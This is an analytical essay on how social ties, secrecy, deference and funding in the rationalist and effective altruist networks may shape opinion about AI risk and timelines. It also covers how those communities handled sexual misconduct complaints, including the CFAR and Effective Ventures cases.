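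In another comment, which Taylor quotes in *Occupational Infohazards*, Salamon said that she had not told people things she believed to be false, but had chosen what to tell them in a more manipulative way than she let on. She said she had also withheld information to keep others from pulling CFAR's plans in directions she didn't foresee. This admission supports Taylor more than anything else the staff wrote, because it came from the person whose conduct was in question. But it concerns how Salamon ran CFAR, not whether anyone's opinion about AI was suppressed.

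Taylor corrected both posts as people replied. Besides the notes about Yudkowsky and Soares, she added Salamon's point that CFAR usually accepted people who did not want to remake themselves. She also withdrew a claim that Soares had complained about Vassar distracting MIRI's employees, after Soares told her he had meant someone else. In another essay, from that December, which LessWrong indexes under *information hazards*, Taylor argues that the concept of an infohazard mostly belongs to a view of the world as a conflict between opposing sides.

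### Secrecy, high stakes and overlapping ties

Taylor's second post is more explicit than her first about what she thinks went wrong. She writes that the main problem was having to think about dark ideas about AI while mostly being unable to talk about them, and being given misleading reasons for keeping quiet, rather than the ideas themselves. She says MIRI asked its staff to believe extraordinary claims about its importance, but withheld both the information they needed to check those claims and the justification for withholding it.

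The secrecy had more power over Taylor because she thought that talking too freely might help to kill everyone, whereas at most companies it might embarrass the firm or help a competitor. She took on more and more responsibility for preventing that catastrophe as she came to see how few others could. MIRI's leaders also told her it was naive to hope to persuade researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to care about the problem. Soares has since said he meant that persuasion might take too long.

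Taylor's account gives much less space to overlapping ties. The next table sorts the pressures by whether they would have remained if she had kept the same job but lived with strangers and spent her evenings with old friends from Stanford. These judgments are inferences from her account.

| Pressure Taylor describes | What it mainly rested on | Would it have remained? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice not to publish a forecast | Fear that discussion would speed up AI | Yes |
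| Rule against asking colleagues about projects | Secrecy | Yes |
| Efforts to convince her that AI was close | High stakes | Yes, but only at work |
| Being told that doubt meant claiming to be better than Yudkowsky | Deference to a respected leader | Perhaps, with less effect |
| Fear of being thought crazy | Standing among colleagues and friends | Much less |
| Distance from family and old friends | High stakes and a social life inside the community | Partly |

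On this account, the two rules that most directly limited what Taylor could say about AI had little to do with her friends or housing. A secretive laboratory whose staff didn't live or socialize together could have imposed the same rules. Her ties may have mattered more to how she coped with the pressure. Someone who hears every day at work that her blog post could end the world might regain perspective by spending evenings with people who find the idea ridiculous, but most of the people Taylor saw in the evening took it seriously.

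Selection may also have played a part, as in the demanding religious groups Iannaccone described. Taylor suspected that MIRI would probably not have hired her if she had been the sort of person who trusted her own judgment over an organization's.

When someone asked about her motives, Taylor said in a later comment that she was wary of criticizing MIRI and CFAR too harshly, partly because she wanted to stay on good terms with people in her old social network. She added that a representative of an organization that had funded her research group had told her the group was more likely to get money if she wrote fewer "accusatory" posts. Taylor was not sure she believed this, and wondered whether criticism might make her seem more important and attract funding. A reader who found much of the comment persuasive replied that some funders welcomed criticism, while others seemed to care more about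 protecting the movement's image. The same reader expected AI considerably sooner than Taylor did, but did not suggest that her longer timelines were disgraceful.

Her case is mixed evidence for the larger theory. She disagreed openly with colleagues while she worked at MIRI, kept her opinion despite their efforts to change it, and published it after she left, which suggests that employment had held back her writing more than her speech. But the stated reason for holding back was the danger of discussing AI. She also had better alternatives than most people in the network, with a Stanford degree and a recent offer from Google, so she was unlikely to stay at MIRI for the salary.

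Taylor wrote that she was "not sad" to have chosen MIRI over Google or academia, and had no reason to think either would have been better for her career or intellectual well-being. MIRI had paid her substantially more than a university would have, and she had worked on interesting problems with very smart people. She had also talked at length with a former senior manager at Google who said the work had traumatized her, and Taylor would not have traded places with her.

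## How far the network shapes opinion about AI risk

Jessica Taylor kept her doubts about short AI timelines while she worked at MIRI, although her colleagues tried to change her mind. Most people have studied the subject less than she had and must rely on someone else's judgment. A community can therefore come to share an opinion without threatening anyone who disagrees. Its members may trust the same few forecasters or compete to look committed, and people who doubt the cause may gradually leave. This can happen among people who have never shared a house or an employer, so agreement within the network does not by itself show that overlapping ties influenced opinion.

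### Whom people trust about timelines

Estimating when AI will match human experts requires weighing trends in computing power, algorithms and investment, and few people have time to do that from scratch. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* gave examples of how people might admit they haven't done so. In one, the speaker adopts the estimate of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, because she seems to have thought about the question most. In another, the speaker has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust.

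In a related survey, conducted in October 2022 and published in March 2023, 91 users of LessWrong and the effective altruist forum named the people whose views on timelines they relied on most, second-most and third-most. They named Cotra and themselves most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The overall picture stayed the same when the organizers gave three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third.

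The organizers also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster, named after Open Philanthropy. A respondent who relied on all three was therefore relying on something closer to one opinion than to three separate ones.

Taylor told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." The survey fits the second half of that remark better than the first. Respondents gave surveys of AI experts less weight than one commenter had expected, but many said they relied mainly on themselves. They may have overstated their independence, since these communities admire people who work out their own view. They also had to decide how much checking makes a borrowed opinion independent. The respondents were volunteers.

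Deference did not always make people more alarmed about AI, since anyone who trusted Cotra over Yudkowsky was following the less alarmed of the two. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky recalls Cotra estimating in 2020 that human-level AI was about 30 years away. When Open Philanthropy's leaders disagreed with her, he recalls, they mostly expected it later.

Someone in another country can read Cotra's report and defer to her without knowing anyone in Berkeley. Friends and housemates may strengthen this effect by repeating the same forecast to each other. If two of them each treat the other's forecast as confirmation, both become more confident though neither has learned anything. One reader hoped the survey would detect some of these "deference cycles", but the organizers had anonymized the answers, so it was unlikely to reveal them.

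Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in AI safety what they expected from AI, and told them to answer from their own model of the world as far as possible. This may reduce conscious deference, but it can't remove an assumption that someone picked up from a colleague years earlier and now regards as their own.

### Competing to look committed

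In 2023, after the collapse of FTX, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, proposed an explanation for why several groups connected to effective altruism and rationalism had behaved recklessly. He argued that the desire to fit in, which makes most people conventional, can make them extreme if the group around them has an extreme standard.

Habryka's account begins with an ordinary group that admires a demanding ideal, such as helping as many people as possible. Members gain respect by showing that they live up to it. If they feel insecure or compete for something scarce, each has a reason to show a little more devotion than the others. Those who don't want to keep up leave, which raises the group's average devotion and therefore the standard for those who remain. Members may end up making larger sacrifices and professing more extreme beliefs.

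A group worried about AI might move toward greater commitment and higher estimates of risk if its members admired people who took the danger seriously. Someone who gave up weekends to work on AI safety would look less serious once a colleague dropped out of a degree to do the same. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% might sound complacent among friends who said 80%, and might start to say 40%.

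Habryka also argued that a group's standard is whatever its members believe the others believe it to be, so it can become stricter than any of them would privately choose. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* contains some evidence that members overestimate each other's strictness. Alignment researchers generally disagreed that people should avoid safety research that might make AI more capable, yet they predicted that their community would see safety and capabilities work as incompatible. However, roughly two-thirds did seem to support pausing or slowing AI development. The researchers may have misjudged their peers because the strictest people write the most on forums, and the result does not show that anyone hid an opinion or suffered for expressing one.

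Habryka thought people stay in a bad social environment even when a few weeks of effort would find them a better one. He advised people to belong to more than one group, and advised groups to avoid attracting people with few other options, who would find it even harder to leave. He also thought secrecy made matters worse, because someone who can't describe a decision to outsiders can't learn that it sounds unreasonable to others.

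He gave the theory at most a 50% chance of explaining the cases he had in mind. FTX, the case he cared about most, was not in the Bay Area and had relatively few connections there, so it is poor evidence about shared houses in Berkeley. He also meant the theory to explain extreme conduct more than forecasts. A person can show devotion by working eighty hours a week and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

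One reader objected that the wider community lacks a leader's control and enforced conformity. This reader had criticized Yudkowsky's work on LessWrong and received many upvotes. The reader thought the danger came when someone put the same ideas into a small company or group house under a bad leader, where a member's income or housing depended on staying. That description fits the accounts of Leverage better than LessWrong, where a critic risks little more than brief discomfort.

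The causation may also run the other way. Most of the people Brennan interviewed about dysfunctional rationalist groups insisted that the beliefs were the core of the problem, though isolation and personal conflicts made it worse. Someone who sincerely expects extinction within ten years has a good reason to give up weekends even if nobody is watching, so an observer can't tell from the sacrifice alone whether conviction or competition produced it.

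### When doubters leave

A group's average opinion can change even if no one changes their mind. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. If the two most skeptical leave, the group's average rises from 50% to 70%.

| Estimates of those who remain | Mean | How far the lowest estimate is below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50% | 40 points |
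| 30, 50, 70, 90 | 60% | 30 points |
| 50, 70, 90 | 70% | 20 points |

The person at 50% began as the group's moderate and is now its skeptic, though nobody has changed their mind. If members leave once they are more than 25 points below the mean, nobody else leaves. If the threshold is 15 points, the person at 50% leaves next and the mean rises to 80%. Rationalists call this evaporative cooling, by analogy with a liquid that cools because its fastest molecules escape.

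At the start, the person at 90% is as far from the mean as the person at 10%, so distance alone doesn't explain why the skeptic leaves first. A likelier reason is that someone who thinks the danger is small has less reason to spend a career on it. In other settings, the more worried people may leave first. When the Amodeis and their colleagues left OpenAI over safety and other disputes, average concern among the remaining staff probably fell. Recruitment can also change the average. If someone at 20% joined the last three people in the table, the mean would drop from 70% to 57.5%.

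Overlapping ties should slow this process because they make leaving harder. If the person at 10% shares a lease and friends with the other four, she may stay, which keeps the group's mean at 50%. But if she also keeps quiet about her view, a newcomer will hear only the other four estimates, which average 60%.

Some effective altruists found that the movement moved away from them as it turned to AI. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how Berkey, an early effective altruist, ended up far from the movement's center. Berkey says that, from a perspective focused on the distant future, global poverty becomes "a rounding error" beside human extinction. A participant in the movement's forum wrote that they felt disappointed and alienated by the dominance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and now disagreed with most of what effective altruism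 is about. Neither account describes losing a home or a friend, but they suggest that people can leave or lose interest because the work no longer matches what they care about.

Nobody has measured how much of the movement's growing concern about AI came from people leaving, new people joining, or members changing their minds. Researchers could separate these causes by surveying the same people every year, provided they kept following those who left.

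People outside the network have also changed their minds about AI. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and found that the expected dates for human-level performance had moved one to five decades closer, depending on the question, since its survey fourteen months earlier. The new respondents came from six leading publication venues, up from two, so a change in who answered may explain part of the shift. Most of these researchers were not under social pressure from housemates in Berkeley, and they had also seen news about AI.

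### Ahmed and colleagues' study of the field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how people concerned with effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk merged into what they call an epistemic community, with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analyzed four parts of its culture: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their view, the community's social life and research reinforce each other.

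They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. By then, the same community has supplied the student's reading, friends and career plan, as well as the standards for judging whether its claims about AI are true. Someone can do all this without living with a colleague.

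*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and uses it to portray close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation and risk groupthink. It proposes that researchers publish their materials and disclose attempts to find flaws in their work, so that outsiders can challenge it. This could help even if the researchers remained friends and neighbors, because outsiders could check the results without knowing whom to trust.

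Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that her team began the research in 2022 and first looked for people in the field through FTX's Future Fund. She described people who felt great urgency, posted research on forums without peer review and built quickly on one another's work. She also said that institutions had fallen for "hype", so she criticizes the field as well as studying it. Her description of the forums can still be accurate, and few participants would deny that most forum posts skip peer review. But starting from one rich effective altruist funder probably led her team toward the most connected part of the field.

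The study examined how the community maintains itself rather than how much a person's friends affect that person's forecast. It deliberately excluded parallel communities, including the AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms such as biased hiring software. A later analysis of co-authorship found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Insularity on that scale can't explain why people in one field fear extinction, because people in the other field are also insular and mostly worry about something else.

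Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's problems by building their own institutions outside universities, but perhaps gave up some of its strengths. Transformer also published a response from a reader who worried about research plans written to suit a funder who wants to convert a certain number of people to full-time work on AI safety. A funder who measures success that way will see a program that talks a student out of the field as a failure, even if the student's doubts are sound.

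### Rewards for disagreement

In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its estimates about AI, which a community that simply enforced one view would be unlikely to do. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* lists the propositions those estimates covered: that somebody will develop AGI by 2043, that somebody will do so by 2100, and that if AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future. Entrants could win by making the fund either more or less worried.

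FTX's collapse that November ended the fund, but Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, held a similar contest in 2023. Its two top prizes, of $50,000 each, went to essays that argued against alarm. One concluded that, judging by financial markets, investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other rejected a comparison with human evolution that some people use to argue that AI could suddenly escape human control.

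Effective altruists also held a contest for criticism of their movement in 2022. One pseudonymous entry, submitted on August 31, warned about relying on a few sources of money, including Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune. It won no prize, though a panelist singled it out for raising an important risk. FTX failed less than three months later. The organizers had evidently given critics a way to raise the right problem, but the judges did not see how urgent it was.

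Prizes also do little for a junior employee who needs to know how a manager will react. Two researchers who published a critique of the methods of existential risk research reported a much worse experience than the prize-winners'. They wrote that they had lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators and mentors because of disagreements over whether to publish, how funders would react and whether the people they criticized would be upset. They didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified, and a skeptical commenter thought people were too quick to treat such fears as facts. The loss of friends and mentors is harder to dismiss, because they said it had already happened. Their account is some of the clearest evidence that intellectual criticism in this network can damage several relationships at once, although they criticized the field's methods, not the claim that AI is dangerous.

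Disagreement about timelines has been common and public. *Thoughts on short timelines*, addressed to rationalists and effective altruists, argues that even 10% is too high an estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years. In 2025 another skeptic wrote on the effective altruist forum that there was essentially no chance of AGI within seven years. Someone compared the five most upvoted personal forecasts on LessWrong and found a median of 25 years, 15 years sooner than Karnofsky's estimate. Yudkowsky and Christiano, two of the people others most often trusted, have debated at length how suddenly AI will overtake people.

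Opinion about when transformative AI will arrive has also moved in both directions. According to Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast popular with effective altruists, OpenAI's first reasoning models made it fashionable in early 2025 to expect transformative AI soon. By the second half of that year, many people expected it even later than they had before those models appeared. That people changed their views so openly suggests that the community does not punish every move toward longer timelines, though these swings might reflect fashion as much as evidence.

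### Friends at AI companies

By 2025, people in these networks worked both at the leading AI companies and at nonprofits focused on the risks those companies pose. An employee of a safety charity may have a partner at Anthropic and a housemate at OpenAI. These ties could discourage the employee from saying that a friend's employer is making AI more dangerous, just as ties to colleagues could discourage them from doubting the danger.

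One forum writer had once considered Open Philanthropy the gold standard of effective altruist analysis but had come to distrust it on AI safety. Some of its leaders were friends with leaders of Anthropic, and the writer thought friendship was often a bigger conflict of interest than money. Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president shows how close such ties can be. But the writer was partly speculating about other people's motives and included no testimony from anyone who had held back a criticism for a friend's sake, which would be much stronger evidence.

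Yudkowsky believes that funding also pushed people toward less alarming views of AI risk. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of funding would depend on holding views roughly like Cotra's on timelines and Joe Carlsmith's on risk. Carlsmith had estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky thinks he got such a low figure by breaking the catastrophe into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. This method is sensitive to small errors. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%, while six at 80% give about 26%. Whether or not Yudkowsky's criticism is right, a skeptic of extreme risk would have found the funder's assumptions easier to accept than MIRI did.

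Yudkowsky invites people to contradict him in the title of his post, and he is recalling private conversations. Even so, his complaint is the opposite of the one usually made by the network's critics, who tend to imagine a doubter surrounded by alarmed colleagues. MIRI's staff could equally see themselves as dissenters from a richer and calmer establishment.

A dispute in 2025 shows the more familiar pressure, on people who are less worried about AI. After three people left the research group Epoch AI to found a start-up, the pseudonymous writer casebash accused them, in *casebash's Shortform*, of destroying a shared resource. Casebash agreed that forecasting groups benefit from hiring people with varied views, but argued that this only works if colleagues who are less worried about AI don't use what they learn to profit from speeding up its development. Otherwise, casebash argued, a funder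 might reasonably value their former employer less.

An Epoch employee replied that this attitude would create an intellectual bubble, and that the field would suffer if it relied on forecasts from "card-carrying AI safety advocates." A charity can reasonably ask staff not to sell its confidential research, but if it guards against betrayal by hiring only people worried about AI risk, funders will learn less from its forecasts. A rule on how employees use information would protect the charity without requiring it to screen them for their beliefs.

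### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

The social origin of an opinion affects how much weight others should give it, but an opinion adopted for bad reasons may still be right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that members of a community would predict early AI 90% of the time if it were coming early and, because they copy one another, 60% of the time if it were not. An outsider who starts at 50% should move to 60% after hearing the prediction, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If members would make the same prediction 90% of the time in either case, the outsider should stay at 50% and look for other evidence.

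Arguments about incentives can also support opposite conclusions, in which case they don't help in choosing between early and late forecasts of AGI. An essay on LessWrong suggested that early dates attract money, and gave the example of the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project won more than a billion euros in funding before many people judged it a failure. A reader replied that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that a biased source can still be right. Years later, a commenter on Cotra's forecast wrote that they had once thought forecasters chose early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI, but now thought the bias had run toward dates that were too late. The commenter admitted that explanations based on social pressure are worryingly hard to disprove.

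Events are a better test of a forecast. The researcher whom Taylor heard about in 2017 expected human-level AI between 2022 and 2032. The early end of that range was wrong. As of December 2026, AI surpasses human experts in parts of mathematics but doesn't match people across most tasks. More than five years of the range remain, and the forecast looks far more reasonable now than it did to many people at the time.

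In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

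| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
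| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd is an insider who co-founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization that gives career advice, and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he reports his own mistakes, including a 7% estimate that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and anyone can check the test scores. He also says his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

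All five rows of the table depend on the same recent acceleration in AI, so they are closer to one success for people with short timelines than to five. They still show that an outsider who dismissed these communities' forecasts as a product of shared houses, and trusted superforecasters or the average AI researcher instead, would have been further from the truth.

The boldest forecasts from inside the network were also too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, described AI automating its own development and becoming superhuman during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, and a preliminary update that summer raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the final jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, although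 they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it. They were grading their own work, but Todd's summary was more favorable, putting progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted speed.

Progress in AI has changed what counts as a dissenting view. Helen Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, notes that forecasts of human-level AI within twenty years once seemed speculative, but now even traditional skeptics often make them. Someone who says fifteen years today may feel like an isolated skeptic in Berkeley, but would have seemed alarmed to many AI researchers in 2017. Surveys that only sort timelines into "short" and "long" will miss this change.

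None of these results tests the other half of the shared view of AI risk, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Good forecasts also don't prove that the forecasters knew what to do. In the debate under *The AI people have been right a lot*, a longtime skeptic admitted that they might not want to accept having been wrong about AI safety because it would hurt their ego. The skeptic still doubted that the movement had improved the course of AI, and noted that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made the idea of dangerous machines familiar long before effective altruism existed.

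## What happened to people who reported misconduct

An accusation of sexual misconduct is often hard to check because it depends on two people's memories of a private moment. In a small community, the people who hear it may be friends with both of them and work for one. Two investigations in early 2023 reported what women in these networks said had happened to them after they complained.

### The two investigations

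For its February article, TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who live among them. Seven women said they had experienced misconduct, ranging from harassment to sexual assault. TIME checked their accounts with others involved in the incidents, with people the women had told soon afterward, and against messages and documents from the time. Such checks can show that a woman complained and how people responded, but they are weaker evidence of what happened in private, because a friend she told the next day heard only her account.

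Much of the alleged abuse took place in the Bay Area, but the women also described incidents in three other states and abroad. Many insisted on anonymity because a small number of people and organizations control the most desirable jobs in effective altruism, and they expected a complaint to affect their careers.

Bloomberg's March article covered rationalists, AI safety researchers and effective altruists. It drew on interviews with eight women at all levels of the community, five of whom said men in it had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. They often described professional consequences as well as social and emotional ones.

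The two articles together have fewer than fifteen separate witnesses, because Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, Sonia Joseph and Rochelle Shen appear by name in both, and some of the anonymous women may too. The reporters were also looking for people with complaints, so anyone who had reported a problem and been satisfied had little reason to contact them. One such person wrote on effective altruism's online forum that a partner had emailed Julia Wise, who handles complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), about an upsetting incident. The writer felt protected, kept going to conferences and later joined CEA's events staff. The couple had few ties to the movement at the time, and the writer thought it would have been easy to leave.

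### Lost friends and lost work

TIME's clearest account of lost friendships concerns a woman who accused a man in the movement of sexual coercion. Aurora Quinn-Elmore, who had mediated the dispute in the San Francisco house, spoke to both of them and recommended that he see a coach about consent, with no further consequences. Quinn-Elmore, who was dating him at the time, told TIME that their involvement had begun before he dated his accuser and continued afterward, and that she did not consider this case an official mediation.

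The woman says that soon afterward, friends began to break off contact in similarly worded text messages, "as if there was a template." Someone may have organized the messages, or friends who knew one another may have discussed what to write. Either way, the friends were acting as a connected group, as Coleman's theory of closed networks would predict. They may have wanted to punish her for complaining, or they may have heard his version first and believed it.

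An informal process can still have a conflict of interest. A court would not let a judge hear a case about her own boyfriend, however fair she tried to be, and a woman who later learns of such a relationship has good reason to distrust the result. Quinn-Elmore, who says TIME's sources misrepresented her and denies defending accused men, also said that accusations in a close community often turn into "reputational warfare", which hurts everyone and divides people. That fairly describes a dispute in a network of overlapping ties, but a mediator who fears division may favor the outcome that disturbs the fewest friendships, and the accused man often has more friends than his accuser.

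Bloomberg reported the most serious professional losses. One woman, whom it did not name, said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her. She said that after she confronted him, employers withdrew job offers, organizers canceled her conference talks, and she was no longer welcome at AI events. The order of events suggests that the confrontation led to these losses, though the employers may have had other reasons for withdrawing their offers.

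A woman who had spoken to TIME later published her own account under the name Lucretia. She described an aggressive reaction from an AI community in Silicon Valley after she reported harm, and believed it had set back her career in AI alignment research. She warned other women to be very careful with anyone who offers to mediate or investigate, because an accused man may choose and pay that person, as she said happened in her case. She hides the identities of the people involved, which makes her account hard to check. Her essay adds detail to the earlier reporting more than it confirms it, because she was one of TIME's sources.

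Lucretia also objected to restorative justice, which Quinn-Elmore said she often used. In this approach, the people involved try to repair harm without relying on punishment. Lucretia traced it to Black and Indigenous communities that wanted to spare offenders from violent police and unfair imprisonment. She argued that wealthy startup founders face much less of that danger, so the same leniency mainly protects them. She thought coaching an offender was worthwhile but far too lenient as the only consequence.

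### Appeals to a man's career and to the cause

Rochelle Shen, who used to run a group house close to the rationalist community, told Bloomberg that a mediator kept asking her to think about what an accusation would do to the man. Shen recalled the mediator saying, "You don't want to ruin his career," and telling her to think of the consequences for the community. The women from the San Francisco house remembered similar advice. A mediator can reasonably point out that an accusation may end a career, especially before she has decided whether it is true, but in these accounts the women being warned were the ones complaining, and their own careers may have been at stake too.

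The woman who said she lost job offers told Bloomberg that others in the community had warned her that accusations like hers set back AI safety. When another woman asked around about stories of misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed the misconduct as minor character flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse.

Such an argument can seem persuasive to someone who shares the community's view of AI risk. If a researcher's work lowers the chance of human extinction even slightly, almost any harm to one person looks small by comparison. But the calculation assumes that nobody else could do his job, and it leaves out the women who stop doing the same work because of him and the colleagues who will trust the field less when they find out.

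Wise (2022) acknowledged this temptation in her guidelines, *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*. She listed the need to avoid holding up hiring and projects too much, given how scarce talent was, as competing with the need to avoid a culture in which productive people can predictably get away with bad behavior. She was not sure her team had the balance right.

### CFAR and Brent Dill

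The best-documented example of an accused person's usefulness counting in his favor comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In 2018, two people publicly accused Brent Dill, who had volunteered and worked for CFAR, of abusing them during relationships with him. A CFAR committee had already investigated earlier claims against him and found no need to ban him. According to Bloomberg, the committee's summary called him an ally who was "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy" and an important hub of the community. The summary was written at the time, so it is stronger evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation.

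The committee was the Alumni Community Disputes Council, made up of three unpaid volunteers. After the new accusations appeared online, CFAR disbanded the council and apologized. It also banned Dill from all CFAR activities and spaces until a better process could review the council's recommendation. CFAR stressed that the ban was provisional and was not a judgment on him, and said it would take the same precaution after any allegation of this kind.

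CFAR published a fuller apology in 2019. It wrote that it had "messed up badly" and could have noticed much earlier, from the evidence it had, that Dill might be harmful. It suspected that letting him attend and help at several events had given him social legitimacy and so made harm more likely. People who meet someone helping at a respected organization's workshop may assume the organization has checked him and trust him more as a date or housemate. Where ties overlap, a good reputation can therefore carry over from one part of life to another as easily as a bad one.

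Some members of the community advised CFAR not to publish the letter, because its length might suggest that CFAR felt largely responsible for what had happened. But a critic who had urged CFAR's leaders to be more candid complained that the first statement left out facts CFAR must already have known, including Dill's friendships with current staff.

Dill did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. In *Brent Dill*, a pseudonymous supporter (Defender, 2026) disputes the public account and asserts that everyone close to the matter accepts Dill's version. Defender also writes that nobody who knows the full story will vouch for it publicly, so readers cannot check these claims.

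Once the accusations were public, opinion turned sharply against Dill. One commenter on the Bloomberg article recalled that almost everyone outside CFAR had demanded his removal. Another, whose own group house had banned Dill, thought Bloomberg had misled readers by leaving out the dates of old incidents and the penalties that followed. Someone replied that the named cases would make the community look better than it was, because women whose communities had supported them would be more willing to let a reporter name the man, while those who had faced retaliation would want to hide every identifying detail.

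### Gopalakrishnan's post

Gopalakrishnan told TIME that three times in one year, men at informal effective altruist gatherings had tried to persuade her to join their polyamorous relationships, and shamed or pressured her when she refused. In November 2022, after an incident of sexual harassment that she chose not to describe, she argued on the movement's forum that effective altruist culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most access to funding and opportunities.

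One commenter called the post bigoted against polyamorous people, and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment", meaning it would make it harder for readers to think clearly about the subject. Many readers downvoted the post, and Gopalakrishnan felt exposed and removed it. CEA's community health team, where Wise works, recalled that quite a few comments were supportive, and wrote to Gopalakrishnan to offer help.

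She worked at Google, so hostile readers had little power over her salary. She described losing the will to keep arguing in front of an unfriendly audience. That can also silence people with an independent income, which suggests that some of the harm of complaining has nothing to do with overlapping ties.

Several readers of the two articles objected to blaming polyamory. Many people, including many women, are happy in such relationships. One reader argued that the risk to colleagues comes from people who are open to new partners, whether single or polyamorous, and that a polyamorous group that isn't looking for anyone new poses no more risk than a married couple. Others answered that polyamory increases the number of people who might proposition colleagues, because it allows people in committed relationships to do so too. The women complained mostly about pressure from men with influence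 over jobs and money, and an unattached man who controls a grant can apply the same pressure.

### How CEA handled complaints

Wise told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year in her seven years in the job, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She doubted that effective altruism was to blame. Some of the accused had attended one event years earlier and had little to do with the movement. She also asked how anyone could tell a community problem from a Bay Area problem. In 2022 she had written that effective altruism seemed "not that different" from other communities in this respect.

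In the same article, Wise summarized the 19 cases her team had handled over about twelve months, mostly in 2021. Some were serious. In one, a person had deliberately put another member in physical danger, and Wise barred that person from CEA's events. Others involved no harassment, including a speaker who seemed to exaggerate their accomplishments and a grant that might have embarrassed a funder, so the 20 complaints a year are not all allegations of sexual misconduct. In another case, a grantmaker had heard a vague report of misconduct, which Wise traced to its source and found to be less serious than it had sounded.

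Wise's options depended on what the person complaining would allow. Some people did not want the accused to know that anyone had spoken. Wise described a composite figure, Steve, who applied to attend a conference after several people had found him intimidating or pushy. She turned him away without telling him why, because none of them had given her permission to explain. She admitted that this would be unfair to Steve if the concerns were false, but she thought fewer people would come to her if she ever broke a confidence.

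#### The case of Owen Cotton-Barratt

A case in Britain showed how friendship could weaken the system. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a director of CEA's parent charity, resigned in February 2023 after reports of sexual misconduct. The charity and its American counterpart, together called Effective Ventures, hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate him and CEA's response. In January 2024 their boards concluded that he had repeatedly expressed romantic or sexual interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, including after Wise had told him his behavior was inappropriate.

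Wise was his friend. The boards found no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her, but no rule required her to hand the case to a colleague, and few people checked her decisions. She alerted the full boards only after TIME had described him anonymously. Before then, she had told two board members something about his behavior, but in their other roles, not as board members. One was his colleague at an Oxford institute, and the other was her own colleague and later her manager.

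Cotton-Barratt said that he deeply regretted his actions and that the findings gave a broadly accurate overall impression, but that he was confused by the finding that he had kept contacting a woman who had asked him to stop. Wise apologized and said she wished she had asked the women for permission to get a second opinion. The boards considered disciplining her team but decided that the mistakes, which they believed were unintentional, did not warrant it. The boards withheld many details to protect the women and advised readers to give the findings less weight for that reason.

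Effective Ventures barred Cotton-Barratt for two years from its jobs, volunteer work, events and shared offices, and required its projects to report any grant application from him to the boards. It thus deliberately let a complaint about his personal conduct affect his work and his access to money. Linking them makes sense when the conduct involved professional power, but it also means that a false accusation could do a great deal of damage, which is one reason the complaints process needs to be good.

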